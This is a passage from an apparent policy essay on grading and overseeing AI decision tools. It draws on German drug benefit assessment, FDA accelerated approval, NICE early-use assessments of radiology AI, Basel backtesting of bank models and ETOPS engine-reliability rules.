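Suppose 20% of patients die with a placebo, 14% with the standard treatment and 15% with a new drug. The new drug's relative risk is 0.75 against the placebo, which looks impressive, and 1.07 against the standard treatment, which looks slightly harmful. Both figures are accurate, but a company that can choose the comparator will prefer the placebo. The committee prevents this by naming the comparator itself, and its choice must follow the principles of evidence-based medicine.

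Companies can object that a trial takes years and that the standard treatment may change before it ends, so a comparison that was reasonable at the start may be disregarded. The committee offers advice on the comparator before the decisive trials begin, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it. Insurers also have seats on the committee and an interest in a cheap comparator, so a public body may not be neutral either. But the committee must at least defend its choice in public, and the company can challenge that choice at the hearing.

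The choice of outcome causes a similar dispute. Companies often measure surrogates, such as tumour size, which change sooner than outcomes like survival. IQWiG normally accepts a surrogate only if randomised trials have shown that treatments with a larger effect on it also have a larger effect on the outcome patients care about. This can delay recognition of a good drug, especially for a disease that progresses slowly, but accepting surrogates without this evidence could mean paying for improvements that patients never notice.

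Polyp-detection software would probably fail this test, because no trial has linked its higher detection rates to fewer cancers.

### Rare diseases and drugs that leave the market

German law presumes that a drug for a rare disease has an added benefit once the EU has approved it. Until the drug's yearly sales exceed €30 million, the committee grades only the extent of that benefit, without a comparator. Kranz, McGauran and colleagues (2024), in *Results of health technology assessments of orphan drugs in Germany*, found that the benefit was not quantifiable in 76 of 97 questions assessed in this limited way. Some drugs later had full assessments, which covered 78 questions. In 42 of these, the company could not prove any added benefit, mostly because it had no adequate comparison with standard care.

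The exception has a reasonable purpose, since trials with few patients are difficult and companies might otherwise not develop such drugs. Kranz and colleagues, who work at IQWiG, reply that randomised trials exist for about two thirds of approved uses but often lack the right comparison. They think most of the unquantifiable benefits would also fail a full assessment. That may be too pessimistic, because drugs with high sales are not typical of the rest. Drugs also did better in full assessments where patients had no established treatment, which is where the case for an exception is strongest.

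IQWiG would make a smaller concession for small groups of patients. It may, for instance, accept a p-value of up to 10% if the researchers justify this in advance. The company would still have to provide a comparison.

A low grade can also deprive patients of a drug. *Ten years of German benefit assessment* explains that other countries use German prices as a reference, so a price cut in Germany can lower prices abroad. A company may prefer to leave the German market instead. Defenders of the procedure can argue that patients lose little if the drug had no proven advantage. This is convincing when a good trial found no difference, but much less so when the company used the wrong comparator or had no suitable data. *“Market withdrawals” of medicines in Germany after AMNOG* sensibly treats these as separate reasons for a failed grade. Even a drug that is no better on average may help someone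 who cannot tolerate the alternative.

### Grading an AI tool by its confidence limit

A regulator could grade decision tools in much the same way. It would choose the comparator and calculate the relative risk of an error, which is the team's error rate divided by the comparator's. The lower confidence limit of the gain is then:

smallest plausible gain = 1 − upper confidence limit of the relative risk

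In the earlier example, dermatologists err in 12% of cases, the program in 9% and the team in 7%. Suppose a trial with separate groups of cases finds exactly these rates, and the regulator applies the German thresholds for serious symptoms.

| Cases per group | Team against unaided dermatologists | Team against the program alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | At least 23% fewer errors: considerable | No proven gain |
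| 5,000 | At least 34% fewer errors: major | At least 11% fewer errors: considerable |
| 20,000 | At least 38% fewer errors: major | At least 17% fewer errors: considerable |

With 1,000 cases, the tool has either a considerable gain or none, depending on the comparator. A seller would choose unaided dermatologists, and would get an even better result by choosing tired or inexperienced ones. The regulator should therefore specify the comparator's skill and working conditions as well as its type. If the law forbids the program to decide alone, dermatologists of ordinary skill are the fair comparator when grading the tool.

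A relative measure also avoids a problem with the gross gain, which is always small where errors are rare. IQWiG prefers relative risks partly for this reason. If a team reduces errors from 1% to 0.8%, the gross gain is tiny, but the relative risk is 0.80, the same as for a reduction from 10% to 8%. Very accurate practices would no longer automatically get low grades, though they would still need very large studies.

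However, relative measures can make a trivial difference look important, and they depend on what the regulator counts. For example, the team makes 22% fewer errors than the program but only 2% more correct decisions. The regulator has to choose the measure before the study, or the seller will report whichever figure looks better. The regulator should also grade missed melanomas separately from false alarms, as IQWiG does with outcomes of different severity.

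Grading by the confidence limit also hides how much a regulator could learn from more testing. Suppose one tool reduces errors by 11%, with an interval from 10% to 12%, and another reduces them by 40%, with an interval from 10% to 60%. Both get the same grade because both intervals start at 10%. With more testing, the regulator could find that the second tool is excellent, but would learn almost nothing useful about the first. Negotiators can set a price from the grade alone, but a regulator needs the whole interval to decide whether to order another study.

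### When the software and its users change

A tablet sold in five years will contain the same substance as the tablets in the trial, but software may change within weeks, and a confidence interval covers only the version tested. The German procedure sets a price about a year after launch, so a grade for a frequently updated program could be out of date before it had any effect.

The users' habits and skills also change, and so can the comparator. In the fact-checking experiment, the team's lead over the AI alone would nearly disappear if the comparison used a newer AI model, even though the team would be no worse at the task.

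Differences between workplaces are easier to deal with. When studies disagree, IQWiG can use a prediction interval, which estimates where the result of the next study would fall. Suppose a tool reduces errors by 3 percentage points on average across many hospitals, with a standard error of 0.5, and the true gain varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 2 points. The confidence interval for the average runs from about 2 to 4 points. The prediction interval for the next hospital runs from about −1 to 7, so the tool might do harm there. A regulator who wants to know whether a gain will hold elsewhere should use the lower end of the prediction interval. Calculating it requires results from several hospitals.

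A regulator cannot do such a calculation for a version that does not exist yet. It could demand a safety margin, as IQWiG does when it assesses non-randomised data from routine care. IQWiG requires the whole confidence interval to lie beyond a stricter threshold than "no effect", because unknown differences between the groups may have distorted the result. It acknowledges that no scientific standard exists for setting this threshold. If a regulator set it at a relative risk of 0.85, the dermatologists' tool would fail the comparison with the program alone at 5,000 cases per group and pass it at 20,000, although the additional cases would provide no information about the next update.

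## Early approval of drugs and health technologies in return for later proof

When a drug's benefit is uncertain, German negotiators pay less for it. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug in the United States before anyone knows whether patients live longer or better with it, provided the company finds out afterwards. NICE now offers similar terms to companies that sell AI to the NHS in England.

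### Approval on a surrogate

The FDA has granted accelerated approvals since 1992, mostly for cancer drugs. To get one, a company has to show that its drug has an effect on a surrogate or intermediate outcome. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025), this effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trials show no benefit or if the company doesn't pursue them diligently.

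A company that is already selling its drug has little reason to hurry the trial meant to confirm that the drug works. Some companies had not finalised a protocol or enrolled any patients more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. In late 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to require that a trial be under way before approval, or within a set time after it. Starting early makes enrolment easier, because patients have less reason to join a trial once any doctor can prescribe the drug. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA also sets conditions such as enrolment targets by the approval date, and that it won't consider accelerated approval if a proper trial isn't feasible.

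The reform also made withdrawal quicker. But the FDA may decide case by case whether a trial has to start before accelerated approval, and its guidance on what counts as "under way" was still a draft in May 2026. According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*, Richard Pazdur, as head of the FDA's cancer centre, would refuse accelerated approval without a trial under way, even if the drug looked safe and effective.

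### How often the proof arrived

In *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed up cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. They counted each use of a drug separately, and 46 uses had more than five years of follow-up.

| Result of the confirmatory trials | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
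| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |
| Neither | 19 | 41% |
| Not yet available | 7 | 15% |

In about half of the 39 uses with results, the effect that the FDA had considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit did predict one. The true share may be lower because the study relied on published data, which OncLive notes could overstate the benefit.

Drugs that failed their later trials did not always lose their approval. Ten of the 46 approvals had been withdrawn, and seven were still awaiting trial results after a median of 6.3 years, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The other 29 had regular approval, but at least nine of those had no proven improvement in survival or quality of life. The FDA can also grant regular approval on the basis of a surrogate, as it did in 60% of the conversions that Liu and colleagues examined. Some of those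 drugs may still help patients, for example by delaying tumour growth, but drugs often received regular approval without the proof that accelerated approval had postponed.

Withdrawals seem to have become faster. Over the period studied, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Part of the fall is probably an artefact, because the figures omit the slowest withdrawals of recent approvals. For example, a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by 2024.

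### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was an injection of synthetic progesterone for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a small study that suggested it reduced early births. The confirmatory study did not verify a benefit, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The company, Covis Pharma, had a hearing at its request in October 2022, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023.

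This was the first time the FDA had forced such a drug off the market. In earlier cases, companies withdrew their drugs once it was clear that the agency intended to act, according to Fortune (2023). Covis had good reason to resist, since it could keep selling Makena while it argued. Doctors had no other approved drug for preventing preterm birth. Women taking Makena risked blood clots, depression and allergic reactions for an unconfirmed benefit.

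More than nine of the twelve years had passed before the FDA proposed withdrawal. A quicker procedure could have shortened only the last two and a half years. To save more time, the FDA would have needed a faster trial or a deadline for the trial's results. Even after the reform, companies will probably get an adequate chance to propose solutions before they lose an approval, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra.

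### What patients gain by not waiting

The best argument for accelerated approval is that patients get years of access to the drugs that do work. Someone with advanced cancer may not live long enough to benefit from a drug that arrives after a perfect trial. A rough comparison sets this gain against the use of drugs that fail. If *p* is the share of drugs that work:

early use of drugs that work = p × years until confirmation

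use of drugs that fail = (1 − p) × years until withdrawal

If half the drugs work and every drug has the same number of patients, the older times of 1.6 and 9.9 years mean that patients spend about six years on drugs that fail for every year of early access to drugs that work. With the newer times of 3.6 years each, the ratio is one to one. This is an improvement, but the ratio overstates it by counting slower confirmation as longer early access.

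Even a ratio of six to one could be worthwhile if the good drugs save lives and the others do little harm. But cancer drugs can have severe side effects, and a patient on a drug that fails may miss a better treatment. Companies can also charge high prices before they finish the trials. BioSpace's *FDA Outlines Accelerated Review Guidelines in Waning Days of Biden Administration* reports that the FDA expects the label to describe any uncertainty about the benefit, which is sensible because patients who know the odds can at least weigh them for themselves.

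### How NICE decides on early use

NICE began its early value assessments in 2022 and now calls them early-use assessments. They determine whether the NHS should use a product, not whether a company may sell it. NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* explains that a committee considers whether the technology could plausibly meet a need at a reasonable cost, and whether the NHS can manage the risks while the company collects evidence. If so, hospitals can pay for it from core NHS funds during that period, normally up to three years. If the benefit is too uncertain, the money must come from companies, research grants or other non-core sources. The committee should be more confident about the benefit when the NHS could not recover its costs if it later stopped using the technology.

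NICE rarely turns down a whole group of products, but individual products often fail. Wong and McArthur, in *Learning While Using*, reviewed twelve assessments published between June 2025 and June 2026 and found that eleven allowed at least one technology. In total, NICE allowed 41 of the 89 technologies assessed.

### Fractures and chest X-rays

In January 2025, NICE allowed hospitals to use four AI tools for detecting fractures on X-rays in urgent care, and restricted a fifth, qMSK, to research. Its reasons appear in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025). In separate studies, the share of fractures that professionals found rose with each of the four tools:

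| Tool | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| BoneView | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | 74% | 83% |
| Rayvolve | 79% | 94% |
| TechCare Alert | 92% | 95% |

None of these key studies found more false alarms. For qMSK, NICE found no study that compared professionals with and without the tool.

All four tools had some direct evidence that people did better with them, but the size of the gain did not decide whether they got permission. TechCare Alert got the same permission as Rayvolve with a gain one fifth as large. Its gain may have been smaller because its readers were radiologists, who had less room to improve.

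That evidence was weak. Most of the studies used old X-rays, and none took place in British urgent care. The readers often saw the image without the patient's history, and they did worse unaided than NICE's experts would expect in practice. The size of the benefit depends heavily on how many fractures readers miss without the tool. With BoneView, readers missed 26% of fractures instead of 39%, a reduction of one third. But doctors reportedly miss or delay only about 3% to 10% of fracture diagnoses. If the tool also cut that by a third, it would prevent one to three missed or delayed diagnoses per hundred fractures instead of thirteen.

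NICE accepted the uncertainty because it considered the clinical risk low. A professional makes the treatment decision, and a radiologist or specialist radiographer later writes the definitive report and can catch a fracture that both the professional and the AI missed.

Chest X-ray software for suspected lung cancer had no such safeguard, because the person who uses it writes the report. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023), the committee restricted all 14 products to research but allowed hospitals already using them to continue under evaluation. It found no relevant evidence for ten of them. Six studies compared specialists with and without software, but it was unclear where the patients had come from. This matters because patients referred by a GP are less likely to have cancer than hospital patients, and their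 cancers may be at an earlier stage and harder to see. A false alarm could lead to an unnecessary CT scan, and a missed cancer could delay treatment.

Both groups of tools lacked evidence from the setting in which the NHS would use them. NICE accepted this gap for the fracture tools because there were signs of a benefit and a later check on mistakes.

### What the later trial found

The committee named one trial, LungIMPACT, as a possible source of useful evidence on chest X-rays. The trial tested qXR, one of the restricted products, and the results appeared in March 2026. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious images to the front of the queue.

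| Median time from the X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Reports came sooner, but patients did not get scans or diagnoses significantly faster, and their cancers were no less advanced. In a statement published by UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that led the trial, Woznitza blames the steps after the report, such as booking the scan and finding a clinic slot. The result for CT scans is precise, but the result for diagnosis is less so because only 558 people had lung cancer. Its confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower.

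NICE's caution about software that prioritises images looks justified. Its committee had thought this function might bring the greatest benefit, which was plausible but turned out to be wrong in hospitals as they currently work. Reporting time had the same weakness as a poor surrogate endpoint in a drug trial. If NICE had allowed the software and asked only for data on reporting times, the company could have supplied excellent results.

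The trial doesn't settle whether the software helps radiologists find more cancers, since the software was available on all days. In 53 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, the AI had flagged the X-ray as abnormal and the radiologist had not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for the diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had flagged the X-ray. An alert might have helped some of them. But the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and about three quarters of those disagreements produced no finding that needed action, so following up every alert would take a lot of work.

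No comparable results exist for the four fracture tools. Their two-year period ends in January 2027, and NICE had not reassessed them by June 2026. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) report in *NICE's early value assessment* that no early value assessment had completed its evidence collection by October 2025. The best evidence so far therefore comes from a product that NICE had kept in research.

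### Trials, money and deadlines

The researchers registered LungIMPACT in March 2023 and began recruiting in July, two months before NICE published its guidance. They switched prioritisation on for some days and off for others, much as the Polish colonoscopy centres did with their software. A regulator could make such switching a condition of early permission.

NICE's fracture guidance suggests that professionals could interpret each X-ray themselves before they look at the AI's result. NICE suggests this only to prevent overreliance and loss of skill, but if the hospital recorded their judgments before and after seeing the result, it could also compare decisions with and without AI for every patient. Professionals might be careless in their unaided judgments if they know that help is coming, so occasional days without the software would still be useful.

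Deciding who should pay for the evidence is harder. NICE makes companies responsible for organising the funding. This seems fair, since they will profit from a good result, but it gives them control over studies that could end their sales, and small companies may not be able to afford good studies. Lovell and colleagues report that a single round of public funding has supported seven projects. LungIMPACT was independent of the manufacturer, but NHS England and a cancer charity paid for it. As a compromise, companies could pay into a fund that an independent body uses to commission the studies.

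Companies also need a reason to finish their trials. Suppose a tool earns its maker £2 million a year and the maker doubts that a trial will succeed. If permission continues until a regulator withdraws it, the maker earns another £2 million for each year it delays the trial. A fixed expiry date means the maker loses that income if the trial is late. The German committee's expiry dates work somewhat like this.

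NICE sets a period for collecting evidence but has no automatic penalty for failure. According to its *Processes for developing guidance in the HealthTech programme*, NICE checks progress after six months, after a year and then annually, and may withdraw a recommendation if the company stops cooperating or the data won't answer the main questions. Lovell and colleagues, who carry out assessments for NICE, object that there are no agreed quality standards and no clear consequences for poor data beyond a greater risk of rejection later. They fear that companies will fail to collect the data they promise, as has often happened with drugs.

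If approval expired automatically, the burden of proof would fall on the company, but patients could lose a good tool because a trial ran a few months late. The regulator could allow one extension if enrolment is on schedule, and let hospitals in the trial keep using the tool until the results are in. It should also specify which software versions the evidence must cover, because a company that updates its software often could dismiss every disappointing result as applying to an old version. When Rayvolve looked like poor value in one study, its maker replied that the researchers had tested an outdated version, which may well be true.

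Lovell and colleagues point out that removing a technology may cost more than setting it up. Experts told NICE that setting up fracture software could cost a hospital between £1,200 and £120,000. Staff may also have lost some of their skill at working without the software by the time it is withdrawn. A hospital that plans for withdrawal from the start, with a short contract and regular practice without the software, can accept weaker initial evidence.

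## Bank trading models and twin-engine aircraft

The FDA took twelve years to remove Makena from the market, mostly because it had to wait for one slow trial. Regulators of bank trading and long-distance flights get their evidence much sooner. A bank learns every evening whether it lost more than its model allowed for, and an airline knows at once when an engine stops. In both fields, regulators count these failures and use the count to decide what the operator may do or, for a bank, how much capital it must hold.

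### Exceptions and multipliers

Banks must hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses, in case their trading positions fall in value. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies, lets a bank calculate the amount with its own model if the bank's supervisor approves. The model produces a daily threshold called value at risk, which losses should exceed on only 1% of trading days.

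A model that sets this limit too low lets the bank hold less capital, so supervisors compare the limit with actual results, a procedure called backtesting. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts its exceptions every quarter, meaning the days in about the last 250 trading days when it lost more than the limit. The count determines a multiplier. In the US version, the bank usually multiplies its average value at risk over the last 60 trading days by this multiplier to get the main part of its capital requirement.

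| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The last column comes from the Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach*, which calls the yellow zone amber. The newer multipliers are lower, presumably because they apply to a stricter measure, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases during a period of market stress. In both versions, five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13% and ten raise it by a third.

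Many large banks don't use the newer version yet. US rules still used the 1996 multipliers in August 2026 (eCFR, the online federal regulations). US regulators proposed a replacement in March but set no deadline for it (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). The EU has postponed its new trading rules to January 2027 (A&O Shearman, 2026, *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks*). The UK plans to apply the part on banks' own models from 2028 (Council of the EU).

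Under the 1996 text, the supervisor raises the multiplier for a bank in the yellow zone unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank might find that its computer divided by the wrong number, that the model left out a type of risk, or that it simply had bad luck. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, and the supervisor can also withdraw approval for the model. These rules are much firmer than SR 26-2, the unenforceable US guidance on bank models in general.

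### How often the count misleads

An accurate model has a 1% chance of an exception each day, so a bank should expect 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is:

P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

For zero exceptions, this is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The probabilities for zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone by chance alone. The same calculation with a higher daily chance of an exception shows how often a poor model stays in the green zone. The probabilities below come from the Basel Committee's *MAR99 Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

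| Days the model really covers | Expected exceptions | Chance of green | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 80.5% |

A model that fails twice as often as it should therefore stays in the green zone 44% of the time. A lower cut-off would catch more poor models but would also penalise more of the accurate ones. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off keeps both mistakes rare.

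The multipliers are supposed to restore the missing capital. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If results follow a bell curve, the true 99% limit is about 1.13 times the 98% limit, and 3 × 1.13 gives the multiplier of 3.4. The Committee writes that it also allowed for "fat tails", where extreme losses are more common than a bell curve predicts. But every multiplier in the 1996 table is within 0.03 of the bell-curve figure, so any such allowance must be tiny.

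The penalties still remove most of the reward for a weak model. On the same bell-curve assumption, a model that covers 97% of days sets its limit 19% too low, which would save the bank 19% of its capital if the multiplier stayed the same. But its multiplier would average about 3.64 over the possible counts, compared with 3.05 for an accurate model, which shrinks the saving to about 4%. A bank that cares only about capital would still slightly prefer the weak model, unless it expects the supervisor to do more than raise the multiplier.

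The newer standard adds a test for each trading desk, a group of traders with its own positions. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must stop using the model for its capital requirement and switch to the regulators' standard formula. This cut-off is lenient, because a model that covers only 95% of days would pass about half the time.

### The base multiplier and the floor

Even a bank with no exceptions has to multiply its measured risk by 3, or by 1.5 under the newer standard. This minimum applies because a 99% limit doesn't show how large losses can be on the worst 1% of days, and a year without exceptions may have been a calm one.

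The Committee also limits how far diversification can reduce a bank's capital requirement. A bank's model may predict that losses on shares and currencies will rarely coincide, making the combined risk much smaller than the sum of the separate risks. Under the Basel Committee's *MAR33 Internal models approach*, the bank must average the two figures. If the separate risks add up to 100 and the model puts the combined risk at 60, the bank uses 80.

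Under the final Basel III reforms of 2017, the total from which a bank calculates its required capital cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. This floor protects against models that are wrong in ways backtesting misses, but it can also cancel the backtesting penalty. Suppose the standard formulas give 100 and the bank's models give 60, so the floor of 72.5 applies. A 13% increase for five exceptions would raise the models' figure only to 68, and required capital would not change. Ten exceptions would raise the figure to 80, and the penalty would take effect. In practice the result also depends on the bank's other business, such as lending, because the floor covers all its risks together.

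### The rule in 2008 and 2020

The binomial calculation assumes that exceptions occur independently, but in a crisis they cluster. In 2008, several large banks had dozens of exceptions, far beyond the red-zone boundary. Because the multiplier stops at 4, a bank with 30 exceptions had the same multiplier as a bank with ten. The Committee's method would have given a multiplier of about 6 for 30 exceptions.

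Critics object that the rule requires more capital when banks can least afford it. Suppose a bank has an average value at risk of £10 million and a multiplier of 3, so it needs £30 million of capital. If a crisis doubles its value at risk and causes ten exceptions, raising the multiplier to 4, it needs £80 million. The bank may have to sell positions in a falling market to reduce the requirement, which pushes prices down further and causes losses at other banks.

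The 1996 text covered part of this problem. When markets change suddenly, a single cause can produce many exceptions, and a supervisor may simply tell the bank to update its model quickly. The Committee wanted this leniency only in the most extraordinary circumstances. European authorities decided that the violent price movements caused by the pandemic in 2020 qualified. The European Central Bank temporarily lowered a separate part of the multiplier, and EU lawmakers let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model.

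A more lasting remedy is to include a crisis in the calculation from the start. After 2008, regulators added a second value-at-risk figure, calculated from a year of severe stress. The newer standard bases its main measure on the worst 12 months for the bank's current positions, using data that goes back at least to 2007. Banks then hold more capital in calm years, and the requirement rises less when a crisis comes.

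The case for leniency is weaker for AI-assisted decisions. If a hospital's diagnostic program starts making mistakes after the hospital buys a new scanner, the mistakes may all have one cause, but each one still harms a patient. Restricting the program for a few weeks would not usually make other hospitals' programs worse, whereas forced selling by one bank makes things worse for other banks.

### How far a twin-engine aircraft may fly

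ETOPS, short for extended operations, is the set of rules on how far an aircraft may fly from an airport where it could land. Regulators measure this distance as flying time on one engine in still air. US rules generally kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of such an airport until more reliable engines arrived. From 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let certain aircraft fly further (Federal Register, 2003).

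Approval has two parts, one for the aircraft with its particular engines and one for the airline. The main measure is how often an engine shuts down in flight, averaged over twelve months. The approval rates in the table come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, and the review rates from the eCFR as of August 2026.

| Longest diversion | Highest worldwide rate for approval of the aircraft | Rate above which an airline must review its operations |
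|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A rate of 0.02 means one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours. The FAA can approve exceptions to the rates in the middle column. An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes only if its manufacturer lists changes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

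Airlines get longer diversion times in steps. These are the main ones in CustomsMobile's *Appendix P to Part 121*, an unofficial copy of the US rules:

| Diversion time | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 75 minutes | The aircraft has a good enough record, even without formal ETOPS approval |
| 120 minutes | The aircraft has approval for at least 120 minutes |
| 138 minutes | An airline with 120-minute authority may use the extra time on flights that need it |
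| 180 minutes | The aircraft has approval for at least 180 minutes |
| 207 minutes | In the North Pacific, for single flights with no suitable airport within 180 minutes |
| 240 minutes | In certain polar and ocean areas, for airlines that already have 180-minute authority |
| Beyond 240 minutes | On specified routes, after two years at 180 minutes or more, including one year at 240 |

There is also a 90-minute category for Micronesia.

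It makes sense to tie diversion times to shutdown rates because, after one engine stops, the other has to keep running until the aircraft lands. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance that the remaining engine will also stop during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. On an eight-hour flight, the two engines run for 16 hours in total, so the chance that either stops is about 3 in 10,000. Multiplying the two chances gives roughly one double failure in 50 million flights, even if every diversion takes the full three hours.

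This calculation also assumes that the engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel can stop both, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. Airlines therefore have to avoid working on two matching critical systems in the same maintenance visit. If they can't, a different technician must work on each system, or a second qualified person must supervise directly. This is a better check than having a second doctor read an image already marked with the program's answer, because it targets the specific way both safeguards could fail together.

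### Service hours or tests

A manufacturer can show reliability through service experience, normally 250,000 engine-hours. Fifty twin-engine aircraft would accumulate this in a year if each flew 2,500 hours. The FAA may count experience on another aircraft towards a lower total, but a significant portion must come from the aircraft in question.

A manufacturer that wants approval when the aircraft enters service can use tests instead. It must design the engines for a low shutdown rate, run them in a long test and then take them apart. It must also fly the aircraft on simulated long routes, including the longest diversions on one engine and flights with the worst likely failures. A third option combines 15,000 hours of service with most of these tests.

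The tests are important because these failures are so rare that even 250,000 hours produce few of them. At the strictest rate, 0.01 per 1,000 hours, the manufacturer should expect only 2.5 shutdowns in that time. An engine that fails twice as often would still have about a 12% chance of appearing to meet the limit, by having two or fewer shutdowns. A model with 97% coverage has almost the same chance of staying green in the banking test.

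When an aircraft is approved through early testing, before it has a record in service, its manufacturer must also report, track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. For twin-engine aircraft, this continues until the worldwide shutdown rate is low enough and the FAA decides that it is stable, according to CustomsMobile. The duties therefore depend on both the size and the stability of the shutdown rate.

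### When engines start to fail more often

An airline has 96 hours to report each unplanned shutdown and must investigate its cause. If its twelve-month rate exceeds the review rate, it must look for common causes and systematic errors in its operations. It must report its findings and any necessary corrective action to the FAA within 30 days. The manufacturer also has to keep the worldwide rate at or below the limit after approval, according to ARSA (2024), an association of aircraft repair companies.

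The rule on airline rates doesn't automatically shorten the permitted diversion time, though the FAA can use its general powers to restrict an airline. This is sensible because a small airline's rate is very uncertain, and when an alarm may be false, an investigation costs much less than a suspension. If an airline has two aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year, a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.06, above every limit in the table. With ten such aircraft, three shutdowns put the airline above the review rate for 180 minutes, but an airline whose true rate is 0.02 would have at least three in about one year out of five.

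The shutdown rate is also an incomplete measure. According to an article in Defense Daily, crews sometimes reduce a faulty engine to idle without shutting it down, and the official rate excludes these cases. In a study the article cites, half of all diversions had non-technical causes, such as ill passengers, and half of the rest involved systems other than the engines. For this reason, the FAA sets separate requirements for fuel, electrical power and fire suppression. The cargo fire-suppression system, for example, must last at least 222 minutes for a 207-minute diversion in the North Pacific, however reliable the engines are.

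Fixed steps can also treat nearly identical aircraft differently. One with a rate of 0.019 qualifies for 180 minutes and one with 0.021 normally doesn't, although chance could easily explain the difference. The GCAA's *CAAP 21 ETOPS* (2005), guidance from the aviation regulator of the United Arab Emirates, allows a continuous curve that relates diversion time to engine reliability. A curve treats similar aircraft more equally, but it is harder to check and gives manufacturers a reason to dispute small differences in the measured rate.

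### Higher costs or a wider scope

The Basel rule makes it more expensive to rely on a weak model, while ETOPS lets an airline fly its twin-engine aircraft farther from a diversion airport as the airline and aircraft build up a record. ETOPS is closer to the proposal by Ferrario, Facchini and Durán because both adjust the scope of use.

A financial cost is a good incentive when the firm that pays it can also fix the fault. Banks know what capital costs them and can work out whether a better model would be cheaper. The capital also provides protection because it absorbs losses. If a hospital paid a fee for each mistake its diagnostic program made, the fee would not protect the next patient, and a rich hospital could keep using a bad program. Limits on the program's scope would protect patients more directly.

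But widening the scope step by step works only if the record from one step is good evidence for the next. An engine does much the same work 100 minutes from an airport as 170 minutes away. A clinic could start by using its program only on moles that dermatologists intend to remove anyway, because the laboratory would then check every answer. Good results on those moles, however, would be little evidence of how well the program handles the less suspicious moles that a dermatologist might leave, where a missed melanoma is most likely.

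Supervisors compare a bank's model with its promised 99% limit, and the FAA compares engines with a fixed rate, so neither scheme measures a gain. Bank supervisors don't have to find out how well a bank would do without its model, so they avoid the hardest part of measuring a human-AI team. The drawback is that a team could meet a fixed error limit even though the program or the person alone would do better.

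Both schemes have a fallback. A trading desk that loses approval for its model uses the standard formula, and an aircraft without long-range approval flies closer to airports. The fallback for a diagnostic program is a doctor working alone, which is safe only if the doctor has kept the necessary skills.

The newer Basel standard also counts a day as an exception if the bank can't calculate its result or its limit for that day. A regulator could similarly count a patient as a missed diagnosis if the clinic never followed up, at least when it had a duty to do so. Clinics would then have a reason to look for the outcomes that are most likely to embarrass them.

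### Hiring, sentencing and diagnosis

Both schemes depend on outcomes that are frequent, fast and undisputed. A bank has a new result every trading day. Engine shutdowns are rare, but regulators can pool millions of flight hours worldwide because engines of the same type are much alike, whereas people who use the same AI program differ far more. In both fields, failures are also visible whatever the operator decided, which is often not the case for decisions about people.

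| Decision | How soon the outcome is known | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | After months or years | What counts as good work, and how rejected applicants would have done |
| Sentencing | After years | Whether an offender who avoids arrest has stopped offending, and whether the sentence was just |
| Diagnosing moles | Within days or weeks if a doctor removes the mole | Whether the moles left in place are harmless |
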